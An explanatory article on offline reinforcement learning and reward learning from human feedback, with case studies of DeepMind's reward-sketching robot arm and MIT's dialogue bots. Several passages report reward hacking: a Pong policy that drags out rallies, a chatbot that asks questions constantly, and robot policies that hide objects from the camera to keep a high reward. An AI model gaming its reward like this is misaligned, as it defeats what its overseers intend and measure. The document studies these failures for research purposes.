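# Learning policies from logged data and human feedback

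## Fixed logs, human judgments and the policies learned from them

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program acts, receives a numerical reward, adjusts its rule for choosing actions and tries again, often millions of times. In the offline version, it learns only from the record and runs no new trials until training has ended. Older papers call this batch reinforcement learning.

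The appeal of learning from logged data is clearest where trials are dangerous or expensive. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medicine, where a half-trained program can't be allowed to treat patients, but hospitals already have the histories of patients treated by doctors. Similarly, a sales chatbot can learn from logged data instead of practicing on live customers. Researchers have also used the method to tune the notifications that LinkedIn sends its users, according to *Conservative Offline RL and Reward Learning*, a 2025 Stanford course lecture.

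Logs often record what happened without any judgment of whether it was good, so people have to supply one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that very simple judgments can be enough. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. About 900 of these choices, which took people less than an hour to make, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The robot kept practicing while people judged it. Much of the difficulty of learning from a fixed log is that this further practice isn't possible.

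### States, actions and values

In a greenhouse, for example, a computer might control the roof vents, a shade curtain and a misting line. The state is the current set of sensor readings (temperature, humidity, soil moisture, the hour). An action is what the computer does for the next ten minutes, such as opening the vents, drawing the curtain or running the mist. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action given the state, and it may assign probabilities to the actions, such as "vents 70%, curtain 30%". Each action leads to a new state and earns a reward, a number that measures how good that step was for the plants. The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, also assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

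The return is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Misting at noon on a hot day may earn a high immediate reward but have a mediocre Q, because wet leaves bring mold a day later. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the policy takes in that state, and the advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). If venting has a Q of 10, misting has a Q of 9 and the policy does each half the time, then V is 9.5 and the advantages are +0.5 for venting and −0.5 for misting.

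Suppose the greenhouse has five years of logged data: states, actions and the states that followed. The behavior policy is whatever produced those actions, here perhaps two growers with different habits and a timer script that a previous owner left running. It may be impossible to write that policy down. Offline reinforcement learning still has to find a better policy, one that at least sometimes does something the log does not show.

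### The barely tried action

Suppose the log does include rewards. At noon on hot days, the growers opened the vents 100 times, drew the curtain 100 times and ran the mist once. Single outcomes vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 2, so the typical error is 0.2 for an average over 100 tries and 2 for a single try.

| Action | Times tried | True value | Typical error | Estimate in one possible log |
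|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the vents | 100 | 10 | 0.2 | 10.1 |
| Draw the curtain | 100 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 9.4 |
| Run the mist | 1 | 9 | 2 | 12 |

A program that picks the highest estimate will run the mist, the worst of the three. With these numbers, that happens in roughly three logs out of ten. If there were ten barely tried actions instead of one, each with a true value of 9, at least one would have a higher estimate than the vents about 97% of the time. Picking the highest of several noisy estimates favors actions whose values are overestimated, and the largest errors occur where there is the least data.

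The problem is worse for an action that nobody tried. A table of averages would leave its row blank, but a neural network returns a number for any input, including a vent angle that appears nowhere in the log. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting mistake extrapolation error and explained why it usually does little harm in ordinary reinforcement learning. A program that overrates misting will try it, get a lower reward than it predicted and lower its estimate. A program learning from a fixed log can't try misting to correct its estimate.

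This is the central case of distribution shift, the mismatch between the situations and actions in the log and those the new policy produces. Misting made up only one in 201 noon actions in the log, but the new policy mists every hot noon.

The error does not stay at noon. Most value-based methods build on Q-learning, which repeats one update over the whole log:

new Q(s, a) = r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next state)

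The target on the right-hand side includes the program's own current estimates, which is called bootstrapping. Suppose hot noon should be worth 10 but the table lists it as 12. Any late-morning action that led to a hot noon then gets a target that is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 too high, the step before that gets one 1.62 too high, and so on back through the morning. This happens even if there are thousands of records of those earlier steps, because the recorded rewards are right and the error comes from the estimated value of the next state. As a result, leaving the vents shut at eleven looks like a good action, even though it overheats the greenhouse.

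Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, express this as an inequality. The total error after an update is at most the new error from that update plus γ times the worst expected error from the previous update. With a new error of 1 each time and γ = 0.9, the bound rises from 1 to 1.9 to 2.71 and approaches 10. They also illustrated the process in a small grid world where the behavior policy mostly walked to the wrong corner. High error began at the moves that policy had rarely or never made and spread to the well-recorded ones.

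Experiments support this, at least in simulation. Fujimoto and colleagues trained two copies of one algorithm on a simulated hopping robot. The first copy controlled the robot, and both learned from the same resulting data. The copy without control did much worse in every trial. When they instead gave the algorithm a million steps from an expert, it soon chose non-expert actions whose values it had overestimated, and it failed to learn. Kumar and colleagues used expert data from a simulated running robot and saw estimated values grow enormous while the actual returns were negative. A larger data set did not fix the problem, so it is something other than ordinary overfitting.

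Unmodified methods can work on logs. Levine and colleagues cite a robot-grasping system that learned an effective policy from about 500,000 logged attempts with plain Q-learning, although live practice afterwards improved it considerably. Much depends on coverage, meaning how well the log represents the situations a good policy would reach and the actions it would take.

A second kind of shift concerns states, and it occurs even when there are no values to estimate. Suppose an expert marks the correct action at every state in the log, and a program learns to copy those marks with an error rate of ε on similar states. One mistake can take the program into a state unlike those in the log, where that error rate no longer applies and more mistakes follow. The best general guarantee on the number of mistakes over H decisions therefore grows as H²ε. If the expert can also mark the states that the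 program itself reaches, the guarantee grows only as Hε. For 100 decisions and an error rate of 1%, H²ε is 100 and Hε is 1.

### Turning judgments into a reward

So far the log has included rewards. A greenhouse log usually would not, so the grower has to say what a good hour looks like. In the standard method, the grower compares two segments, which are short runs of recorded states and actions, and chooses the better one. This choice is called a preference label. A reward model, typically a neural network, is then trained to assign a number to each step so that the preferred segment in each pair gets the higher total.

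The link between totals and answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write R(A) for the sum of the modeled rewards over the steps of segment A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

Equal totals give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess Elo ratings, where the point difference between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

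Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, summed over all stored comparisons. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the person's choice. If the model's total for A is 1 higher than its total for B, the loss is 0.31 if the grower picks A and 1.31 if the grower picks B. In the second case, training narrows the gap between the totals or reverses their order. When the grower calls a tie, each option counts for half.

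This model wrongly assumes that people's error rate falls to zero as the reward gap grows. Real people misclick and look away at some constant rate, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were coin flips, which caps the predicted preference at 95% however large the gap. The formula also depends only on differences in reward. Adding 5 to the reward of every step changes no prediction when the segments have the same length, so comparisons cannot determine the reward's zero point. A preference between two whole segments also does not show which moment decided it. In *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) regard this as a general difficulty with the approach.

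People can give feedback through ratings as well as comparisons, for instance by marking how far along a task is at each moment of a recording. These progress ratings carry more information per recording, but people must keep a steady scale. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. In their simulated robot tasks, a reward model that learned from comparisons also worked much better than one that learned from numerical totals. In Atari games, neither was consistently better.

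People also give feedback through reactions that nobody asked for. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes an existing division between explicit feedback, which a person gives deliberately, and implicit feedback, which has to be inferred from something else, such as a facial expression. A grower who keeps overriding the greenhouse computer is giving implicit feedback, and so is a chatbot user who leaves in the middle of a conversation. Such feedback is easy to collect in large quantities, but a user may leave because the answer was useless or because it was complete.

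In a correction, a person supplies the better action. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), a design for an interface that collects several types of feedback, applies corrections to single states or short segments. A program can imitate the corrected action directly, or a reward model can learn to score it highly. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) pairs comparisons with another kind of feedback, a yes-or-no label for whether the behavior was safe.

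A theory that Metz and colleagues build on treats all of these kinds of feedback as choices from a set of options. A comparison is a choice between two segments. A correction is a choice of one action over the others possible at that moment, including the one in the log. This lets a single reward model learn from several kinds of feedback at once. The theory's weakness is that the designer has to guess the set of options when the person was only reacting.

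### Staying near a reference policy

A reward model is reliable near the behavior that people judged and may be badly wrong elsewhere. A common precaution is to start from a reference policy, often an imitation of the people in the log, and to charge the new policy for departing from it. The charge is the KL penalty. For a single state the objective is

maximize: average reward under π − β × KL(π, π_ref)

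where KL(π, π_ref), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average under π of log(π(a)/π_ref(a)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The coefficient β sets the price of departure.

This problem has an exact solution:

π(a) = π_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Putting both terms of the objective under one logarithm shows that the objective equals β log Z minus β times the divergence between π and the policy in the formula. Z does not depend on π, so the objective is largest when the divergence is smallest. The divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when π is the policy in the formula.

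Suppose that on a dry evening the reference policy vents with probability 0.5, draws the curtain with probability 0.3 and mists with probability 0.2, and that the reward model scores these actions 0, 1 and 2. Let β = 1. The weights are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 and 0.2 × 7.389 = 1.478. Dividing by their sum, 2.793, gives probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The average reward rises from 0.7 to 1.35, with a divergence of 0.32, for a net score of 1.03. A policy that always misted would have a reward of 2 but a divergence of 1.61, so its net score would be 0.39, below the reference policy's 0.7.

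With β = 10 the probabilities change only slightly, to (0.46, 0.31, 0.23). With β = 0.1 misting has a probability above 99.9%. An action that the reference policy never takes keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward. Adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change the probabilities, so it doesn't matter that comparisons can't determine that constant.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty when the policy is a language model. The penalty keeps the model close to the text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the output from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Levine and colleagues describe the same formula for problems with many steps, with Q in place of the reward and the behavior policy as the reference.

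However, the penalty doesn't account for how much evidence supports a score. If the score of 2 for misting is a mistake, the formula still raises the probability of misting from 0.2 to 0.53. Lowering the score itself where data are scarce is called pessimism. The penalty can also restrict a policy unnecessarily. Levine and colleagues give the example of a log of purely random behavior, which contains plenty of data on every action. A program could safely choose the best action, but a strong KL penalty would keep it acting at random. Kumar and colleagues proposed a looser rule that forbids actions the behavior policy hardly ever took and doesn't restrict the probabilities of the others.

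### What is frozen

The word "offline" can refer to the behavior, to the feedback or to both, and a good deal turns on which.

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) repeatedly asked people about a fixed log of behavior. Their program trains several reward models from different random starts and searches the log for pairs of segments on which the models' predictions differ. If a fraction p of the models predict that the person will prefer segment A, the pair scores p(1 − p), which is highest at an even split. A person watches replays of the top-scoring pair and picks one, without running anything new in the real world. In one test, the log held a simulated robot's trips between random points in a maze, and the person wanted counterclockwise laps. No recorded segment contained a full lap, but the final policy made laps by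 joining pieces of different trips.

In the reverse arrangement, people give all their feedback first and the policy keeps acting afterwards. Christiano and colleagues tried this by asking all their questions at the beginning of training. The reward model captured only part of what people wanted, and the policy found behavior that nobody had judged. In the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long rallies. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a policy increases its measured reward through behavior that people did not want. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback should generally continue during training.

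Chatbot training often follows this second arrangement, even when people call it offline. In the standard recipe that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the stored comparisons are fixed, but the language model writes new answers throughout training and the reward model scores them. Producing these answers takes only computing time, and they reach no users, whereas trying new actions in a greenhouse would kill some plants.

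In the strictest setting, both the log and the human judgments are fixed. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes this as the standard setting for offline learning from preferences, in which the learner has a log without rewards and a stored set of labeled pairs from that log, with no further interaction. The labels in such research often don't come from people. In the experiments of *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a script generated them from the simulator's true reward for all but one data set. Such results are useful for judging the learning algorithm, but they provide little evidence of how well it works when people hesitate or misread a clip.

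### From judgments to a policy

There are two ways to learn a policy from a log and a set of judgments. The more common way is to train a reward model first. The grower compares a few hundred pairs of segments, and a reward model trained on the answers assigns a reward to every ten-minute step in the five years of data. Any offline reinforcement learning algorithm can then run as if the rewards had been in the log from the start. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) did this with comparisons from crowd workers, and could use three different offline algorithms because the two stages are separate.

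A small number of judgments is enough to put the whole log to use, but the reward model introduces a second source of error. It can misjudge a step, and the value estimates can then exaggerate the mistake. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also points out that the reward model learns to predict comparisons but is used to train a policy, so a model that predicts comparisons well can still lead to a poor policy.

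The other way trains the policy directly on the preferences. Given a policy and its reference, the exact solution above also determines the reward for which that policy would be optimal, up to a constant that drops out of every comparison. The policy can therefore replace the reward model in the Bradley-Terry formula, which is the idea behind direct preference optimization (Rafailov et al.). This removes both the separate reward model and the maximum over estimated values. However, the method learns only from pairs that someone judged, so it doesn't use the unjudged data that makes up most of a log.

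The nine cases below differ in whether the behavior or the feedback was fixed, what people judged, and whether the policy was learned from those judgments directly or through a reward model.

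## DeepMind's robot arm: people draw reward curves over old recordings

The first case uses a reward model to get from judgments to a policy, which is the more common route. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) used this approach at DeepMind on a real robot arm that learned from camera images. The arm learned to lift a green object, to stack it on a red one and to lift a cloth. People watched recordings and drew a curve of how well each attempt was going, rather than writing a formula for the reward.

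### The store of recordings

The arm works over a basket 35 cm square. Ten times a second, the policy sets the gripper's speed and rotation and opens or closes its fingers. Three cameras around the cage and three on the wrist record each episode, which usually lasts 20 seconds, or 200 steps.

The team stored everything the arm did, whatever its purpose or quality, in a database called NeverEnding Storage, which grew to over 400 hours. The behavior policy was a mixture of scripts, earlier trained policies and people steering the arm by remote control. Sometimes a person took over from a policy in the middle of an episode, and the later robot system π*0.6 also learns from this kind of correction. Even among the human demonstrations, about 15% ended in failure.

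The lifting and stacking experiments used 193 hours of recordings with red, green and blue objects. About 41 of those hours came from lifting and 56 from stacking, so each task made up less than a third of the recordings. Another 71 hours came from a script that moved the gripper to random places and opened and closed it at random. The gripper occasionally picked up or pushed an object but mostly moved through empty air. The cloth experiment used a separate 191 hours of recordings with a soft ball, a rope and a cloth.

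### Drawing progress

To introduce a new task, a person first steers the arm through some examples. People then label recordings in an interface that shows a video frame above a graph. Dragging the cursor along the time axis changes the frame, and the cursor's height sets that frame's reward, from 0 to 1, according to progress toward the goal. A green band at the top of the graph is only for frames in which the arm has achieved the goal. A curve for stacking might climb as the gripper closes on the green block, fall if the block slips, and end in the green band when it rests on the red one. Cabi and colleagues call this reward sketching.

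One person can label hundreds of frames a minute by drawing reward curves. A single curve over a 200-step episode orders up to 19,900 pairs of frames, because it orders every pair whose heights differ, whereas a preference label orders only one pair of segments.

People sketched reward curves for 894 episodes of lifting, 1,201 of stacking and 585 of the cloth task, between 1.6% and 3.2% of the episodes available. The team used about a tenth of the sketches to check the reward model and the rest to train it. They included episodes from other tasks to expose the model to a wider range of situations than good attempts contain.

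### Why the reward model ranks frames

The people who drew the curves agreed well on which moments of an episode were better, but not on the overall scale. Suppose one person draws a frame with the gripper above the green block at 0.3 and a frame with the block in the air at 0.6, while another draws the same two frames at 0.1 and 0.35. A network trained to predict the heights of the curves would get two contradictory targets for each frame and predict values somewhere between them, even though both people agree that the second frame shows more progress.

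Cabi and colleagues therefore compare frames only within one episode. Write r(x) for the reward that the model gives frame x. If the person drew frame y more than 0.2 above frame x, then

ranking loss = max(0, r(x) − r(y) + 0.1)

Both curves above meet that condition, so in both cases the model must score the second frame at least 0.1 higher than the first. If it scores them 0.50 and 0.55, the loss is 0.05. Once the gap reaches 0.1, the loss is zero and the pair no longer changes the model. The Bradley-Terry loss, in contrast, keeps falling as the gap widens.

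Ranking within episodes leaves one thing undetermined. A model could order every episode perfectly and still score the best moment of a failed attempt above the end of a successful one. A second loss prevents this by using the green band, the one part of the scale with a fixed meaning:

success loss = max(0, 0.9 − r(x)) if the person drew x above 0.85
success loss = max(0, r(x) − 0.7) if the person drew x below 0.85

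The total loss is the ranking loss plus 10 times the success loss. If the model gives a finished stack a reward of 0.8, the success loss is 0.1 and adds 1 to the total, 20 times as much as the ranking error in the example. Finished states should end up at 0.9 or more and everything else at 0.7 or less.

### Scoring the whole store

The trained reward model scores every frame in the store, including the great majority that nobody has sketched. If the arm picks up the green block during a stacking episode, that episode becomes a useful example of lifting. An hour of random movement provides mostly low-reward examples. For the next task, people draw new curves, and a new reward model scores the same recordings. The amount of drawing per task stays about the same as the store grows.

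The policy then trains on small batches of recorded sequences. A batch drawn uniformly from the store would contain little data from the new task, so the team took 75% of each batch from the whole store and 25% from the task's own episodes. If a task makes up 1% of the store, this raises its share of a batch to about 26%.

The learning algorithm closely resembles one called D4PG, which trains two networks. One estimates Q by predicting the whole distribution of possible returns rather than only their average. The other is the policy, and training shifts its actions in whatever direction raises the estimated Q. Since the arm earns a reward at every step, a policy that finishes the task early collects the high reward for longer. In some stacking episodes, the trained arm was faster than a human operator.

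This algorithm has no KL penalty, pessimism, or other mechanism to keep the policy near the actions in the log. Fujimoto and colleagues saw similar methods fail in this situation.

### Delusions and their repair

The first policies for a task often reached states that the reward model scored highly but people did not want. Cabi and colleagues call these errors delusions. They give no examples, but *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) shows several from simulated tasks. In one, a policy that should have lifted a banana-shaped object dropped it while the gripper was outside the camera's view, and the predicted reward stayed high. In a stacking task, the policy hid all the objects from the camera. A simulated walker held a walking pose without moving.

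Xu and Denil trace the problem to states far from the ones people labeled. This is distribution shift again, but the error is now in the reward instead of the value estimate, which makes it harder to fix. Live practice normally corrects an overestimated value. But when the arm tries a behavior that the reward model overrates, the model gives it another high score, so practice reinforces the mistake and a person has to look at the recording to catch it.

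The DeepMind team ran each new policy on the arm, added the episodes to the store and drew reward curves for some of those that showed a delusion. They retrained the reward model on the larger set of curves and used it to train the next policy. The model's scores were typically satisfactory after two or three rounds. For stacking, the successive policies trained on about 82%, 94% and 100% of the data the team eventually collected. In typical episodes, the first policy picked up the green block and dropped it, the second tried to stack it and the third succeeded.

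The log was frozen during each round but grew between rounds. The final policy therefore learned from a log that included its predecessors' failures, and from sketches people had drawn to address those failures. The team also trained several policies at once and briefly tried the most promising on the arm, which is easier than choosing one from the log alone. Cabi and colleagues report success rates only for the final policies, so their results can't show how well a log frozen from the start would have worked.

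Xu and Denil tried to suppress delusions automatically. They trained a separate classifier to recognize states where the reward model is reliable, and set the reward to zero wherever the classifier's output was 0.5 or less. The labeled states serve as reliable examples, but there is no matching set of unreliable ones, since the policy's own episodes contain both kinds. A classifier trained to treat every state in those episodes as unreliable eventually suppressed the reward for good behavior too, so Xu and Denil assumed that a certain fraction of the states were reliable. In simulated lifting, assuming one half worked best, and the resulting policies did about as well as those trained on the true reward.

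They also tested a simple form of pessimism, which takes the lowest score from several reward models. On the walking task it helped at first, but the policy soon got worse because none of the models was reliable in the states the policy reached. The classifier did better and could save people some drawing, but it still requires new trials because it learns from what the policy does when it runs.

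### What the final policies could do

The team tested lifting and stacking under three conditions. The normal condition used rectangular green blocks that were common in the log and large red objects near the center of the basket. The hard condition used more varied objects, with smaller red ones in different places. In the unseen condition, the green objects had never appeared in training. Each condition had ten starting positions, the same for every policy, and a person judged whether each attempt succeeded.

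| Training | Lifting: normal / hard / unseen | Stacking: normal / hard / unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80% / 80% / 50% | 60% / 40% / 40% |
| Without the random script's data | 80% / 70% / 20% | 50% / 30% / 30% |
| Only the task's own data | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% / 0% |
| Value network predicts only the average return | 30% / 20% / 10% | 20% / 0% / 0% |

For the cloth, the policy succeeded in 74% of 50 episodes with random starting conditions.

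Each condition had ten positions, so one attempt is worth ten percentage points. A true success rate anywhere from about 45% to 97% could plausibly produce 8 successes out of 10, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. The gap between the third row and the full method is much larger. Policies trained only on the task's own data succeeded in 1 of 60 attempts, compared with 35 of 60 for the full method, even though all four rows used the same reward model for a given task.

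This is strong evidence that recordings from other tasks helped, though the reason is less certain. Some of the benefit may come from quantity alone, since the task's own data came to 41 or 56 hours, against 193 for the full log, and the team didn't test a mixed log of the same small size. Cabi and colleagues emphasize variety, and suggest that it explains why a standard algorithm worked here after failing on logs from a single expert or a single learning program. That fits the argument about barely tried actions. Recordings of attempts to lift something contain few pointless movements, so the value network has little data showing that they deserve low ratings.

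The evidence that the random script's data helped is much weaker. Without that data, successes fell from 35 to 28 out of 60, a difference that chance could easily produce. The largest gap, for lifting unseen objects, was three attempts.

Later simulations support the use of mixed data, though adding more doesn't always help. In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model to tell demonstrations from a larger pool of unlabeled episodes, then used it to score all the episodes. On an insertion task, they kept the same 189 demonstrations and added unlabeled episodes, and performance rose to expert level. They also doubled the data for four other tasks by adding episodes from poor policies. On one walking task, their method's score barely changed, while the score for plain imitation of the whole log fell 37%. On a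 humanoid running task, their method's score fell 27%.

Żołna and colleagues used a more cautious algorithm, critic-regularized regression, which imitates a logged action only if its estimated value is higher than that of the policy's own choice. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) compared it with D4PG on a simulated arm. With true rewards, D4PG reached reasonable scores on two of four tasks. With a learned reward, it failed on all four, while critic-regularized regression scored about as well as it had with true rewards. That study used a fixed log, with no rounds of correction. The success of a D4PG-like method on DeepMind's real arm may therefore have depended a good deal on people repeatedly correcting its reward model.

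The same experiments suggest that far fewer labels can be enough. Konyushkova and colleagues labeled each step as success or failure in only 16 to 47 successful episodes per task, and treated every unlabeled frame as a failure. The resulting policies performed nearly as well as those trained on true rewards. But the labels came from the simulator and had none of the disagreements that led Cabi and colleagues to rank frames.

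### Learning live to insert a USB key

In a separate experiment, Cabi and colleagues trained a policy from scratch, without the stored recordings, to insert a USB key into a computer's port. They kept training it on the arm while a person refined the reward model.

The team first recorded 100 human demonstrations and sketched reward curves for them. During training, the person added about 65 more sketches. The success rate, averaged over three repetitions, passed 80% within 8 hours. A safety controller limited the arm's force, and each attempt began with the gripper somewhere in a region 6 cm across.

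Insertion took about 165 sketches in all, against 1,201 for stacking, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison because insertion involved one object and a small workspace. Live training has a clear advantage in dealing with delusions, since a person can correct the reward model while the policy is still learning, without waiting for a full round of offline training. However, every attempt at live training takes a working day of robot time. Training from stored data needs the arm only for new recordings and tests, and researchers can try many algorithms on the same data.

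### Tasks that a curve does not suit

Sketching works when a person can tell which of two moments is further along in the task. Cabi and colleagues note that this is hard for walking, because one stride looks much like the next, and for tasks in which the right speed varies. They also found that the trained policies remained sensitive to large changes in the setup.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, report that repetition is still a problem for newer methods. When a robot has to put away several objects, picking up the second looks almost the same as picking up the first, even though the task is further along. A model that is given only the current frame may score both alike. DeepMind's reward model had no memory of earlier frames, so it would have this problem even if people drew perfect curves.

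### Replacing the person who draws

Much of the later work tries to avoid human labels. Zhang and colleagues point out that people notice problems such as an unstable grasp, but automatic labels are available in far larger numbers. The easiest automatic label to compute is elapsed time, which counts a frame halfway through a successful recording as 50% progress. This estimate is wrong whenever the robot waits, searches or spends a long time lining something up.

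Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text, so they can rate video frames directly. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) asked one to estimate, as a percentage, how complete the task was in each frame of a robot video. These percentages amount to a reward sketch. When the frames were in order, the model tended to return steadily rising numbers whatever the robot did. Its estimates became much better when the researchers shuffled all but the first frame, because it then had to rely on what the frames showed.

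In *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback*, Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a fixed log to train a policy for a real robot. The log held 485 attempts by an imperfect policy to pull a sleeve onto a person's arm. They had GPT-4o compare 4,000 pairs of images from the log, trained a reward model on its answers, used that model to score the log, and trained the new policy with an offline algorithm. In one test, the policy dressed a robot arm that stood in for a human arm and had an unfamiliar shape and pose. It covered 83% of the arm's length on average, against 32% for a policy that imitated the log. On a manikin, both covered about 90%.

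GPT-4o made some mistakes that a person probably would not. It sometimes missed that the robot was still holding the garment and concluded that the person was already dressed, and once it reported a hanger that wasn't there.

Human rewards still gave better results than model-generated ones when Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) compared them on a real robot arm in *RoboReward*. They first tested 22 vision-language models on recorded robot episodes, and none was best across all the tasks. They then trained the arm on two tasks, moving a toy monkey and opening a drawer, with 20 test attempts each. With a person judging success, the arm succeeded in 75% and 90% of attempts, respectively. When they used their own specially trained model instead, it reached 50% and 80%, and with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 it reached 10% and 45%.

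*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) combined progress within a recording with comparisons between recordings, which DeepMind's ranking loss left out. Its data set has over a million recordings, many of them failures. Nobody has to draw a curve for a failed attempt, because the training only requires it to rank below a successful one. The model was scored on how well it ordered failed, partial and successful attempts in recordings from unfamiliar scenes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The score rose from 0.31 with progress labels alone to 0.64 with comparisons and failures added. In offline training on a mixture of expert and poor demonstrations, the new rewards gave 2.4 times the success rate of the best alternative.

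Liang and colleagues also used a smaller version of Lee and colleagues' model to train a robot live, and found that the model often gave the highest reward when the robot picked up the wrong object. Because the same model determined when an attempt had succeeded, the episode ended there and the policy learned to repeat the mistake.

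## MIT's chatbots: learning from how people replied in logged conversations

DeepMind's team needed people to draw hundreds of curves for each new task. In a chat, the user already responds to what the program writes, so researchers can look for signs of approval in the logged replies. Natasha Jaques and colleagues at MIT trained chatbots this way in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They repeated the work with a larger log in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020).

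The first log held 14,232 exchanges, each a user's message and a bot's response. People had typed whatever they liked to more than 40 chatbots on the team's website. These bots differed in design and training text, so the behavior policy was a mixture of their policies.

Training offline was partly a safety measure. In 2016 Microsoft had to delete a chatbot within a day of its release because it had learned to praise Hitler. With a fixed log, the team could remove abusive messages before training and test each new bot before releasing it to the public.

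### Rewards computed afterwards

The team wrote formulas that turned the logged text into rewards. For sentiment, they used an existing neural network trained on Twitter to predict which of 64 emojis fits a piece of text. They gave each emoji a positive or negative weight, so the bot's response got a high reward if the user's reply suggested smiling faces. For laughter, they counted strings such as "ha" and "lol" in the reply. They also counted the words the user typed and the turns in the conversation.

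Other formulas scored the bot's own responses. A response received 0.5 for containing a question word and another 0.5 for containing a question mark, on the theory that good listeners ask questions. The website also had buttons for voting a response up or down, and the team used these votes as a separate reward.

The MIT team did not train a reward model on people's judgments, a difference from OpenAI's later method that Jaques pointed out in a 2023 interview on the podcast Talk RL. A reward model can score a response that nobody has seen, but laughs can be counted only for responses that a user read, so the MIT bots could learn about people's reactions only from what was already in the log. However, the team could easily try a new reward. They could write another formula, apply it to the same conversations and train another bot in about half an hour on one graphics card.

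### Twenty thousand actions at every step

The state was the conversation so far, and the action was the next word. The vocabulary had 20,000 words, whereas a typical video game offers about eight actions. Since a response could be up to 30 words long, there were about 10¹²⁹ possible responses.

Suppose a user mentioned a new puppy and the logged bot replied "that is great". The log contains the user's reaction to that reply, but nothing about the other 19,999 words the bot could have chosen after "that is" in that conversation. The Q-network still returns a value for each of them.

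Suppose also that every word has a true value of 1 and that the network's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The largest of 20,000 such errors is typically about four standard deviations, or 2, so the highest estimate will be about 3. With eight actions, the highest estimate would be about 1.7.

As in the greenhouse, bootstrapping carries this error back to earlier steps. The team used a discount factor of 0.5 in 2020, so the target for the word "is" is 0.5 × 2 = 1 too high. If the alternatives to "is" are overrated in the same way, the target for "that" is 1.5 too high, and the error approaches 2 as it moves back through the conversation. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would approach 18. A real network's errors are not independent, so these figures are only a guide, but they show why a large vocabulary makes the problem of barely tried actions much worse.

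The bot that the team trained with plain Q-learning asked questions at every turn and made every response as long as the limit allowed. One of its questions was "where did you say to me?" The constant questions were reward hacking, because the formula gave a higher reward for them. The broken English came from overestimating the value of phrases that never appeared in the log.

### The lowest of five estimates

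The first remedy is a form of pessimism. Dropout is a common training technique that switches off a random part of a neural network. The team left it on when computing the value of the next state, ran the network five times with different parts switched off, and kept the lowest result:

Q(s′, a′) = min over i = 1…5 of Q(s′, a′; dᵢ)

where dᵢ is the i-th random choice of parts. Suppose the five runs value a well-documented word at 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.1, and an undocumented one at 0.8, 1.5, 2.6, 3.5 and 4.1. The second word has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.0, but the lower minimum, so the update prefers the first.

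Taking the minimum works only if the runs disagree. All five come from one network with one training history, so they may all score the same word too high, and then the minimum is too high as well. Xu and Denil ran into the same limit when they took the lowest score from several reward models.

### A KL penalty inside the Q-function

The second remedy uses something that the greenhouse lacks, a good model of normal behavior that doesn't depend on the log. The team had already trained language models on film dialogue and casual Reddit conversations. Such a model gives the probability of every word in any context, so it can serve as the reference policy. The new policy started as a copy of it and maximized

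average total reward / c − KL(π, π_ref)

where c sets the price of departure, as β did earlier, and the divergence now covers whole sequences of words. Written for single words, this becomes a new definition of Q:

Q(s_t, a_t) = average under π of the sum, from step t to the end, of [ r/c + log π_ref(a|s) − log π(a|s) ]

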